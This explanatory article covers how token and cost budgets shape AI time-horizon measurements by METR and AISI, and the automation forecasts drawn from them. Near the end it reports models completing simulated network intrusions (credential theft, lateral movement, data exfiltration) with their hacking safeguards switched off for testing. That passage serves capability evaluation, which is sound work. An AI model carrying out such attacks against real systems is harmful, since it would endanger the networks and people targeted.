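# How the inference budget changes AI time horizons and the automation dates extrapolated from them

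## What a time horizon measures and what an agent's work costs

A time horizon measures how well an AI system can work on its own. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the system's predicted success rate is 50% (or another stated rate). METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, introduced the measure in March 2025. Its chart of time horizons against model release dates has since become a common starting point for forecasts of when AI could take over software work, including AI research. A model's time horizon depends partly on how much computation the testers let it use, which costs money.

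### Tokens, agents and scaffolds

A large language model reads and writes text in tokens, fragments that average roughly three quarters of a word in English. Running a trained model is called inference. Every token takes computation, so the companies that sell access to models charge by the token, usually more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. Many current models write long stretches of reasoning before they answer, and the customer pays for those tokens too.

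A model on its own only returns text. A developer turns it into an agent by adding a scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. The scaffold runs a command the model has written, adds the result to the record of the work so far, and calls the model again. This repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches its inference budget, which is the most an agent may use on a task, in tokens, dollars, submissions or parallel attempts.

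### From timed people to a fitted curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) set out the method using 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take a person from about one second to 30 hours. Identifying which of four files is a shell script takes three seconds, repairing the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation takes nine minutes, and rewriting a slow program for testing trading strategies to run 30 times faster on a graphics processor takes eight hours.

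Skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average then made more than 800 timed attempts at the tasks, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. If a fourth person gives up, that attempt is excluded. The researchers estimated times for the 21 tasks that had no usable ones.

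The agents attempted each task about eight times, and each run counted as a success or a failure. For every agent the researchers fitted a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that statisticians use for yes-or-no outcomes:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *t* is how long the task takes a human, *p* is the agent's probability of success on it, and *h* and β are fitted parameters. The slope β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The parameter *h* is the 50% time horizon, because when *t* equals *h* the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half.

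Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6, with logarithms to base 2. The formula gives it a σ(1.2), or 77%, chance of success on a 30-minute task, which is two halvings below the horizon, and a σ(−1.2), or 23%, chance on an eight-hour task. Its chance of success reaches 80% only when the task is about 24 minutes or shorter, a fifth of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

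A two-hour time horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long an agent can run unattended. According to METR's explanatory page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success can differ widely from one task to another. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would have led to success on some of the tasks with mixed results, but probably on very few of those it always failed.

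A time horizon also depends on which people the agent is compared with. These people start each task without prior context, like a new hire or a freelance contractor. When METR gave some of its own internal programming issues to contractors and to the people who maintained the code, the contractors took five to 18 times longer.

### The trend

The horizons rose exponentially with release date. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, released in spring 2025, had one of 110 minutes. The estimated doubling time of the best available horizon was 207 days (about seven months), with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Fitting the 80% horizons instead gave 204 days.

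Progress has sped up since. METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, with public models reaching horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers a program can check. At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold when it doubles every seven months.

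Other sources give different figures. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives the original plot a doubling time of four months, probably because METR kept adding models to the plot until May 2026 and recent models lie on a steeper line. Even in the 2025 paper, a fit to the 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of 143 days. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that the newest models finish tasks of about a working week, which is 40 hours at eight hours a day, rather than 27.

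METR needed harder tasks because agents could solve nearly all of the old ones. When an agent fails so few tasks, there is too little data to show where its success curve crosses 50%. METR warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the old suite. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), a member of METR's staff, gave the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

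Longer tasks raise another problem, because few people will complete them while being timed. About an eighth of the task lengths in the 2025 paper were estimates. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the share at 29% by the time METR had enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. Faisal reports that most of the task lengths in the November suite are estimates.

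Uncertainty in the human times affects the estimated horizons much more than their doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while treating the human times as uncertain, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. Counting the failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the doubling time could be wrong as well.

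Equal steps on the chart also differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. They found that difficulty barely rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

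The November results were weaker on tasks where no program can check the answer. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, although the newest systems had moved from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar". Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal reports that the author and investor Ramez Naam calculated time horizons at 80% success from data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published about their own internal work. Naam's horizons were about nine minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI, while METR's chart would suggest figures 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's own adjustment, so the exact multiples should be treated with some caution, but a different adjustment would probably not remove a gap that large.

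In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extended their trend and projected that the time horizon would reach one working month, 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. A horizon of 27 hours in November 2026 that doubles every 3.6 months would reach 167 hours around September 2027. Both forecasts are capability-only extrapolations, meaning that they extend the time-horizon trend without accounting for what the work costs.

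### What a person costs and what an agent costs

The cost of having a human do a task is the hours it takes multiplied by the hourly wage. At an illustrative $100 an hour, the eight-hour graphics-processor task costs $800.

The agent's cost takes a little more work to calculate, because the model rereads the whole record of the job at each step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to that record, 400 written by the model and 600 returned by its tools, the record is 200,000 tokens long after 200 steps. Its average length over the job is half that, so the model reads about 20 million tokens and writes 80,000. At $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, the reading costs about $60 and the writing $1.20. These are illustrative round numbers, and providers often give a discount on text the model has read before.

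The cost ratio is what the agent costs on a task divided by what a person costs on the same task. Here it is $61 divided by $800, or about 0.08. Cost parity is when the two cost the same, a ratio of 1.

| Steps the agent takes | Agent's cost | Person's cost | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | $61 | $800 | 0.08 |
| 400 | $242 | $800 | 0.30 |
| about 730 | $800 | $800 | 1 |

Doubling the number of steps makes a run cost about four times as much, because the record is longer and the model processes it more times. Discounts reduce this increase, as do scaffolds that shorten the record, but the added cost of a long enough run can cancel out even a large saving. All of these figures are for a single attempt, whether or not it succeeds.

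The choice of human for the comparison changes the ratio just as much. If someone who already knew the code could do the job five to 18 times faster than a newcomer, as in METR's small internal comparison, the human cost at the same wage would drop from $800 to between $160 and $44. The 200-step run that looked cheap would then have a cost ratio between 0.38 and 1.4. An insider may well earn more than $100 an hour, which would lower the ratio, though hardly by a factor of 18. Errors in the estimated task lengths also affect the ratio. If the true human time is half the estimate, the human cost halves and the ratio doubles.

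METR's chart doesn't show what an agent's work costs. It plots time horizons, measured in human time, against model release dates. Two agents that solve the same tasks get the same time horizon even if one spends $60 on each attempt and the other $6,000. Nguyen and Fithian note that the method also ignores how long AIs take to finish, and the formula above has no term for tokens or dollars.

The budget still affects the result. METR lets each run continue up to a token and time limit, then checks whether the model had enough tokens. An agent that would have found the answer at step 400 fails if its budget ends at step 200, and enough such failures shift the fitted curve toward shorter tasks, which shortens the horizon. The *h* in the formula is therefore the horizon at a particular budget. A generous budget shows more of what a model can do, but the result may also include successes that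 no employer would pay for. Researchers disagree about whether the newest agents are getting cheaper or more expensive relative to people as their tasks get longer.

A 27-hour horizon therefore doesn't show how much of its length depends on the inference budget, or how long the horizon would be if running the agent could cost no more than paying the person it replaces. Capability-only extrapolations give roughly the right dates for automation if this affordable horizon keeps pace with the measured one. If it lags, there will be a period in which agents can do some kinds of work, including AI research, but people still do them at lower cost. The question is how long that period would last.

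## How evaluators set the budget

An agent that can't solve a task may keep trying until someone stops it, so evaluators set a limit. They usually cap its turns (the steps it takes), tokens, running time or spending, according to *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. These limits keep tests affordable and results comparable, but evaluators who use them also assume that a larger budget would barely change the result. AISI thinks this was mostly true until late 2025. Earlier models lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes, so extra tokens mostly added cost.

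### Turns, tokens, time and money

A limit on turns controls spending only loosely, because it ignores how much the model reads at each step. In the earlier example, going from 200 steps to 400 raised the cost from $61 to $242. A token limit is closer to a cost limit, although prices per token differ between models. A dollar limit caps what a buyer cares about, but after a price cut, the same model might finish a run that previously hit a $20 limit. How much a model can do within a time limit depends partly on how fast the provider runs it.

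The simplest approach is to give every task the same limit. If the limit is $50 and a person costs $100 an hour, the agent can spend twice what the person would cost on a 15-minute task, but only a sixteenth on an eight-hour task. The limit is therefore stricter on long tasks, even though the agent needs to spend more on them.

Longer tasks need more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* looked at the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of AISI's own cybersecurity tasks. This minimum rose roughly in proportion to the time the task takes a skilled person. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and an agent that fails one of them may only have run out of tokens. One of AISI's simulated cyberattacks takes an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it on a budget below 30 million tokens.

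An evaluator could instead scale the budget to the task, for example by letting the agent spend as much as it would cost to pay a person to do it. Every task would then have the same maximum ratio of agent cost to human cost. The evaluator could also fix only the average budget and let the agent spend more on tasks that look difficult. That would probably produce more successes for the same total spending, but it requires judging each task's difficulty in advance.

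### Attempts, submissions and what the agent knows

An evaluator can use the same number of tokens for one long run or several short ones. A long run gives the agent time to explore and to fix its mistakes, while several short runs raise the chance that at least one succeeds. The short runs help only if the evaluator accepts several submissions or the agent can identify which of its answers is right.

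METR runs each task six times in Time Horizon 1.1, the larger suite it introduced in early 2026, but scores each run separately. The repeats make the estimate more precise without giving the agent more chances to succeed. An agent that succeeds on 30% of its attempts at a task would average 30% under this method. If it needed only one success in six independent attempts, its chance would be 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%.

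Counting only the best results can greatly lengthen the measured horizon. In November 2025, METR calculated a horizon for an imaginary agent that matched, on each task, whichever real agent did best. The result was about 10 hours, compared with 2 hours and 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the OpenAI coding model METR was evaluating. METR warned that the 10-hour figure was biased upward, because choosing the best results after the fact favors lucky runs.

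Evaluators also decide whether to tell the agent its budget. A person with a day to work will plan differently from one with a week, and an agent may also plan according to its budget. In a July 2026 note on ways of measuring capability, METR recommends telling both people and agents their budget and how their work will be scored, though it is unclear how much difference this makes. An agent that hasn't been told its limit may also run out of tokens before submitting a working solution it has already found.

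### METR's plateau rule

METR set the token budget for its original suite by its effect on results. Kwa and colleagues gave the models "sufficiently high token limits to reach a plateau in success rate", the point where more budget adds almost nothing to the share of tasks solved. METR therefore intends the horizon as a ceiling, meaning the length of task a model can manage when it isn't limited by tokens.

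The ceiling also depends on the scaffold, because an agent that can't keep track of a long job gains little from a large budget. METR tests each new model on a small set of development tasks and chooses a scaffold before the main runs. When it ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, on a slightly different set of tasks, the estimated horizon fell below one hour. AISI added a tool that condenses the record of earlier work so its agents could make use of 50 million tokens.

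METR has published few figures for its token and time limits. It gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt on the original suite, the highest budget METR had used until then. It does not state the limits on its page about Time Horizon 1.1.

The harder tasks that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November 2026 probably need much larger budgets. AISI found that the number of tokens a task needs grows in proportion to the time it takes a human, raised to a power between roughly 0.7 and 1, so a 27-hour task needs 10 to 27 times as many tokens as a one-hour task. AISI says a one-hour task takes millions. A limit of 32 million tokens could easily cut off runs that would have succeeded on tasks that long, unless newer models use far fewer tokens.

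Because the rule only requires the budget to be large enough, the total spent on a run is a poor measure of how much the result required. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max made some productive use of its 32 million tokens, but METR found only modest gains beyond five million. At an illustrative $3 per million tokens, using the whole budget would cost $96, and stopping at five million would cost $15. Paying a person $100 an hour for a task as long as the model's horizon would cost $270. The ratio of model cost to human cost is therefore 0.36 with the whole budget and 0.06 with five million tokens, for nearly the same horizon. Comparing METR's total spending across models has the same problem, because some budgets extend much further past the start of the plateau than others.

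### Charting the horizon against the budget

METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5 included a chart that helps with this problem, because it plots time horizons against cost. METR didn't rerun the models at each budget. It ran each model once under a constant, high token limit and then worked out what would have happened if it had stopped the runs earlier. For a budget *b*, the result of run *i* is

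$$y_i(b) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if run } i \text{ succeeded at a cost of at most } b \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Fitting the usual logistic curve to these results gives the horizon at budget *b*. Repeating the fit for many values of *b* gives the whole line on the chart. Four invented runs show how the counting works:

| Run | Result at $1 | Result at $5 | Result at $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
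| Correct answer after $0.60 | Success | Success | Success |
| Correct answer after $4 | Failure | Success | Success |
| Correct answer after $15 | Failure | Failure | Success |
| No answer by the $20 limit | Failure | Failure | Failure |

Cutting long runs short gives a full curve cheaply, but it probably makes agents look worse at low budgets than they are. An agent with a $20 limit may spend several dollars checking an answer that it would have submitted immediately with a $1 limit. METR's July note points out that cutting a long run short is equivalent to doing a short run only if the agent's behavior doesn't depend on what it expects to happen later. The low-budget end of the chart also matters most for affordable automation.

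The dollar figures are also weak because METR used the prices of o1, an older and expensive OpenAI model, to estimate costs for o3 and GPT-5. If the true prices were a fifth of o1's, every cost on those two lines would be five times too high. Because the chart's cost axis is logarithmic, this error would shift each line sideways without changing its shape or the horizons it reaches, but it would seriously distort a comparison with human wages. These prices are partly why researchers disagree about whether agents are becoming more expensive relative to people.

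Some lines on the chart are nearly flat and then jump at the end. METR later explained that the scaffold reminds a model to submit its solution when it has almost run out of tokens. Until the model submits, the run counts as a failure, even if the model already has a working program, so several runs can turn from failures into successes at almost the same budget.

The jump in GPT-5's line suggested that METR might have stopped the runs before performance leveled off. If the agent had finished its solution long before the reminder, a higher limit would only have delayed the jump. If it was still improving the solution, a higher limit would have led to more successes. Both cases produce a flat line followed by a jump, so the chart can't be used to tell which one occurred. Running the model again with a higher limit would help, as would scoring its unfinished work at intervals, where checking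 doesn't take too many resources.

METR's November 2025 chart for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max uses the same counting method but plots tokens instead of dollars. This removes the guesswork about prices, but METR warns against comparing the absolute token counts of different models. METR ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max through an interface that doesn't let the scaffold request several alternative next steps at once, so each action used more tokens, which is one reason the model got such a large budget. To get three alternatives when the record is 50,000 tokens long, the scaffold may have to send the record three times, using 150,000 tokens instead of 50,000.

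The token chart is better for checking whether each model's line has leveled off. METR concluded that the models shown were unlikely to benefit from higher budgets, even though some lines still jump at the end. The chart is reasonable evidence for that conclusion about those models on the 2025 tasks, but much weaker evidence about later models working on tasks that take days.

### A fixed limit of 2.5 million tokens

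For its main series of cybersecurity horizons, AISI estimates the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time with at most 2.5 million tokens per task. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, AISI keeps this limit fixed so that results remain comparable. A model from 2026 gets the same limit as one from 2024, so a longer horizon can't simply come from a larger token allowance.

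The limit also keeps the test from becoming too easy. Without it, AISI says, "success rates are so high that time horizons become impossible to calculate". AISI's longest task takes a person 12 hours. If a model solves nearly everything up to that length, a horizon of 15 hours fits the data about as well as one of 100 hours. METR had the same problem with its old suite. Even with the limit, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved almost all of the longest tasks, so the upper ends of the error ranges for their time horizons are very high.

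AISI later published estimates that put the best models' horizon at roughly 14 hours with a budget of 50 million tokens, compared with two hours at 2.5 million. It used a penalized logistic fit, which penalizes extreme parameter values and so gives a finite estimate even when models fail few tasks. The longest task in AISI's earlier analysis was 12 hours, so unless AISI had added longer tasks by then, the 14-hour estimate extends past the data and should be treated as approximate.

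A limit of 2.5 million tokens is far below what an employer could afford. At $3 per million, that many tokens would cost $7.50, less than 1% of the $1,200 that 12 hours of human work would cost at $100 an hour. Actual prices may be lower. At $3 per million, 50 million tokens would cost $150, but in AISI's tests with that limit, the average run cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60. Some runs ended early, and discounts on text the model had already read probably explain much of the remaining difference. Evaluations become expensive mainly because they need many tasks and several runs of each.

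### When the choice of budget matters

METR and AISI can use such different budgets because the definition of a time horizon doesn't fix one. METR's July note treats the agent's score on a task as a function of spending, *s*(*x*), and the agent passes if its score at some fixed budget reaches the score a person achieved. According to the note, this budget need not equal the cost of the person's work, although matching it would be a natural choice because it makes the result easier to interpret. The value of *x* is high under the plateau rule and low in AISI's main series, and both produce a valid time horizon.

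If scores level off at low spending, any reasonable budget gives about the same result, and the raw score is good enough for most purposes, according to the note. If scores keep rising, the result depends on where the evaluator stops, and a measure of capability has to take spending into account. The plateau rule then gives no clear answer, because there may be no plateau.

METR's 2025 software results look more like the first case and AISI's cybersecurity results more like the second. AISI has asked evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, so that readers can tell a weak model from one that ran out of budget. Readers also need the success curve to see how the horizon would change at another budget.

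## How success rises with more tokens and more attempts

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI, 2026) measured how success changed with the number of tokens used for 12 models on seven benchmarks, with limits of 5 million to 100 million tokens per run. Extra tokens raised success a lot on some kinds of task and hardly at all on others. At large budgets, newer models usually scored higher than older ones.

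### The tests

Six of the models were tested on five of the benchmarks under identical conditions. Three are from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), all released between May 2025 and March 2026. Two benchmarks cover software work. In TerminalBench the agent does tasks by typing commands into a computer, and in SWE-Bench Pro it changes the code of real programs. FrontierMath has expert-level math problems with answers that a program can check. Humanity's Last Exam has specialist questions from many academic fields. HealthBench has medical conversations, and a second model grades the replies against checklists that doctors wrote.

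For the other two benchmarks, both in cybersecurity, the researchers reused results that AISI had collected under similar rules. Ten models attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks, where an agent proves that it has broken into a system by retrieving a hidden piece of text. Five models attempted The Last Ones, the simulated cyberattack that takes an expert about 20 hours.

The researchers raised the token limits and made sure that agents could use the extra tokens. Whenever the record of a run passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier steps with the model's own summary of them, a technique called context compaction. Agents could also submit up to 999 answers in one run, but a separate model ended the run if three or more answers in a row were equivalent.

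On the five main benchmarks, each model did ten runs of each task. In five of those runs, the scaffold showed the agent whether each answer was right or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned, and the run ended at the first fully correct answer. In the other five runs, the scaffold returned only "Your answer has been saved", so the agent had to judge whether to try something else. The cybersecurity agents always learned whether they had succeeded.

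The success curve uses the same cutoff as METR's charts, but averages the results of the *N* runs instead of fitting a logistic curve to them:

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t)$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if any answer in run *i* was correct and 0 otherwise, $\kappa_i$ is the number of tokens the agent had used when it first answered correctly, and the last term is 1 if $\kappa_i \le t$ and 0 otherwise. On HealthBench, $s_i$ is the best score in the run, and on The Last Ones, the curve shows the share of the attack's 32 steps that the agent completed.

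A curve of this kind can never fall, because a run keeps credit for a correct answer even if the agent later replaces it with a wrong one.

### Gains beyond the usual budgets

McFadyen and colleagues compared success at their own limits with success at the limits that other evaluators typically use. Those typical limits are hard to find, because 42 of the 61 published sources they reviewed gave no token limit and 57 gave no cost limit. Where a benchmark limits time or turns instead, they estimated how many tokens their own agents had used when they reached that limit.

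| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit in the study | Gain in percentage points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

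The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget (the gain divided by the base-10 logarithm of the increase), so that benchmarks with very different increases can be compared. The researchers concluded that raising budgets beyond the usual levels adds little on the two software benchmarks. That looks right for SWE-Bench Pro, where nearly doubling the budget added 0.3 points. But on TerminalBench the new limit was only 37% above the highest usual one, and 1.3 points is a lot for such a small increase. The rate of nine points per tenfold increase is rough, since it depends on an estimate of the usual limit, but the small gain is weak evidence of a plateau.

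Evaluators already allow software agents millions of tokens. In its summary of the research, AISI reports that raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on the software benchmarks by about 25%. An agent limited to 1 million tokens would therefore look worse at software work than it is.

Gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam vary widely between models, with spreads of 11 and 10 points around the averages. The FrontierMath result is especially uncertain because it is based on only 12 problems, so solving one more adds eight points. The newer models may also have seen some of these public problems in training.

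### Which curves were still rising

To decide whether a curve had leveled off, the researchers measured the gain from the last doubling of the budget and converted it to a rate per tenfold increase. They counted growth as weak if that rate was below one percentage point, which means the last doubling added less than 0.3 points. This is a demanding definition of a plateau, since a curve can fail to meet it and still be rising too slowly to matter to most buyers.

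By this rule, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million. About 8% of those cybersecurity tasks went unsolved until the budget reached at least 10 million tokens, according to AISI, and the latest models scored even higher with 100 million or more.

On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, leveled off early, while later ones generally kept improving with more tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, every model improved beyond the usual token limit, but without feedback only Opus 4.6 was still improving at 5 million tokens. SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern, and on HealthBench all six models leveled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

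A curve can be flat because the agent stopped before using its whole budget. Without feedback, every HealthBench run and 98% of Humanity's Last Exam runs ended because the agent kept giving the same answer, long before it ran out of tokens. On TerminalBench, 34% of runs without feedback used up their budget. The HealthBench result therefore shows that these agents stopped producing new answers under this scaffold. A scaffold that made them look up evidence or try a different approach might still gain from the extra tokens, so McFadyen and colleagues treat all their gains as lower bounds.

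### Reach, efficiency and reliability

A newer model can have a higher success curve because it solves tasks the older one never could, because it needs fewer tokens, or because it succeeds more often on tasks both can solve. McFadyen and colleagues call these reach, efficiency and reliability, and they measure each separately.

A task is within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two runs, which excludes most lucky successes. Efficiency is the number of output tokens the model used to solve the tasks within its reach, and reliability is the share of runs in which it solved them. The researchers fitted each measure against the models' release dates, adjusting for task difficulty. The table shows the fitted change from the oldest model to the newest, which were released ten months apart for the main benchmarks and a year apart for the cybersecurity tasks. The token figures are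 converted from logarithms.

| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Output tokens per solved task | Reliability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 | no clear change | +61 |
| Capture the flag | +49 | −75% | +22 |
| TerminalBench | +25 | −33% | +15 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | no clear change | +22 |
| HealthBench | +10 | −49% | no clear change |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | −19% | +10 |

Reach improved on all six benchmarks, reliability on five, and efficiency on four. The efficiency comparison may understate the token savings, because newer models also solve harder tasks, which take more tokens. When the researchers compared only the tasks that every model could solve, the saving rose from 33% to 39% on TerminalBench but fell from 75% to 60% on the cybersecurity tasks.

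These savings don't translate directly into lower costs. The efficiency measure counts only tokens the model writes, and in the earlier 200-step example almost all of the cost came from tokens the model read. A newer model may also cost more per token.

A low fixed budget can understate newer models because they can solve additional tasks when given more tokens. Suppose an older model solves 30 out of 100 tasks, using at most 2 million tokens on each. A newer model solves 35 within 2 million tokens and another 25 with up to 20 million. The newer model leads by 5 percentage points at the 2-million-token limit and by 30 at the 20-million-token limit.

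On some benchmarks, newer models gained more from extra tokens. The researchers calculated how much each model gained per tenfold increase in tokens after it began to solve tasks, then compared the models' ranking by gain with their ranking by release date. The correlation between the rankings, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.94 on the cybersecurity tasks, 0.6 on TerminalBench and FrontierMath, and between −0.07 and 0.2 on the other three benchmarks. Newer models also tended to start solving tasks at lower budgets, so a low limit still captures part of their improvement.

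Progress on individual tasks is also less even than the curves suggest. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

### Trying again, with and without feedback

Agents did better on all five main benchmarks when they could submit more than one answer. Averaged over the runs with and without feedback, success rose from the first answer to the last by 6 points on FrontierMath, 10 on TerminalBench, 14 on both HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam.

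Feedback on whether an answer was right made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where further attempts added 25 points with feedback and 9 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16 points with feedback and 13 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback made no statistically significant difference to eventual success. Feedback may have mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam because a model answering an obscure academic question has little to check its answer against, whereas an agent working on a TerminalBench task can run its own program and see whether it works.

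Most of the gain from extra answers came early. Three or four answers were enough for 90% of that gain on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, while Humanity's Last Exam took 12 or 13. On TerminalBench, agents needed five answers with feedback and 14 without it. Feedback could therefore save many tokens there, even though it didn't clearly raise the final success rate.

Even the gains without feedback depend on someone being able to recognize the right answer afterward, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct. When McFadyen and colleagues credited only one answer per run, such as the last, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. In a small pilot, having a language model choose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

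Results with feedback are a fair guide to what an agent could do when fixing a program, because an employer can often run tests on each attempt. They are a poor guide for work such as legal analysis or research planning, where an expert may need hours to check an answer, and the token count doesn't include that time.

### One long run or ten short ones

An agent with 10 million tokens could use them in one run or in ten runs of 1 million each. McFadyen and colleagues estimated the results of both options from runs they already had, counting a task as solved if any run solved it.

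| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Budget at which ten runs become better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% | 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% | 219,000 tokens |
| TerminalBench | 66% | 72% | 5–10 million tokens |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% | 9–10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% | 23–30 million tokens |

The success rates are for the largest budget tested on each benchmark. A HealthBench answer counts as a success if it scores above the median of 0.38. Splitting the budget across several runs worked well on questions that a model answers directly. On tasks where the agent has to explore files or run programs, a short run may end before the agent reaches a solution. For example, at a total budget of 5 million tokens, each of ten TerminalBench runs gets only 500,000.

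Some of the HealthBench gain may come from grading errors. The researchers checked the grading model against two stronger ones and found that it scored 17% of answers at least 0.2 too high and 18% at least 0.2 too low. They argue that these errors cancel out, which is true of an average score. But when only the best of ten runs counts, one inflated score is enough for a success, and a score that is too low on another run doesn't offset it. Grading errors can't explain the 19-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam, where the grading model wrongly accepted only one of 2,186 incorrect answers.

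The newest models gained least from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. If this holds on longer tasks, evaluators will need to pay for long runs, rather than sets of cheaper short ones, to find out what new models can do.

### Budget and model on a simulated network

A cyber range is a simulated network that an agent has to attack from beginning to end, as one long task. To finish The Last Ones, one such range, an agent has to explore a company's network, steal credentials, move between machines and copy data out of a protected database. Folkerts and colleagues described the range in a 2026 paper and, as McFadyen and colleagues note, found that differences between leading models are often clearer at high budgets.

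The success curves on this range leveled off for the oldest and newest of the five models, probably for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, seems to have got stuck, and extra tokens within the limit did not help. Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, leveled off with most of the attack complete. The three models released between them were still making progress at 100 million tokens, so a larger budget would probably have helped them most.

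AISI has since built harder ranges. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the hardest has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its builders did not deliberately leave any route open. Of the OpenAI models tested, GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking.

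Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's solutions took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

With the larger budget, both Astra models solved the range every time, so GPT-6.2 Astra's improvement over GPT-6 Astra shows up only in the cost. If AISI had stopped every run at $168, GPT-6.2 Astra would have had the higher success rate, because about half of its successes would have become failures, compared with more than half of GPT-6 Astra's.

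GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to explain. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI acknowledges that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that in coding tests, GPT-6 Astra used a third as many tokens as Sol, at 2.5 times the price per token. If the same ratios applied to the range and efficiency were the only difference, Sol would have needed about $515 for an attack that cost GPT-6 Astra $429, only 20% more. But Sol would have used three times as many tokens, so a token limit could easily have stopped it.

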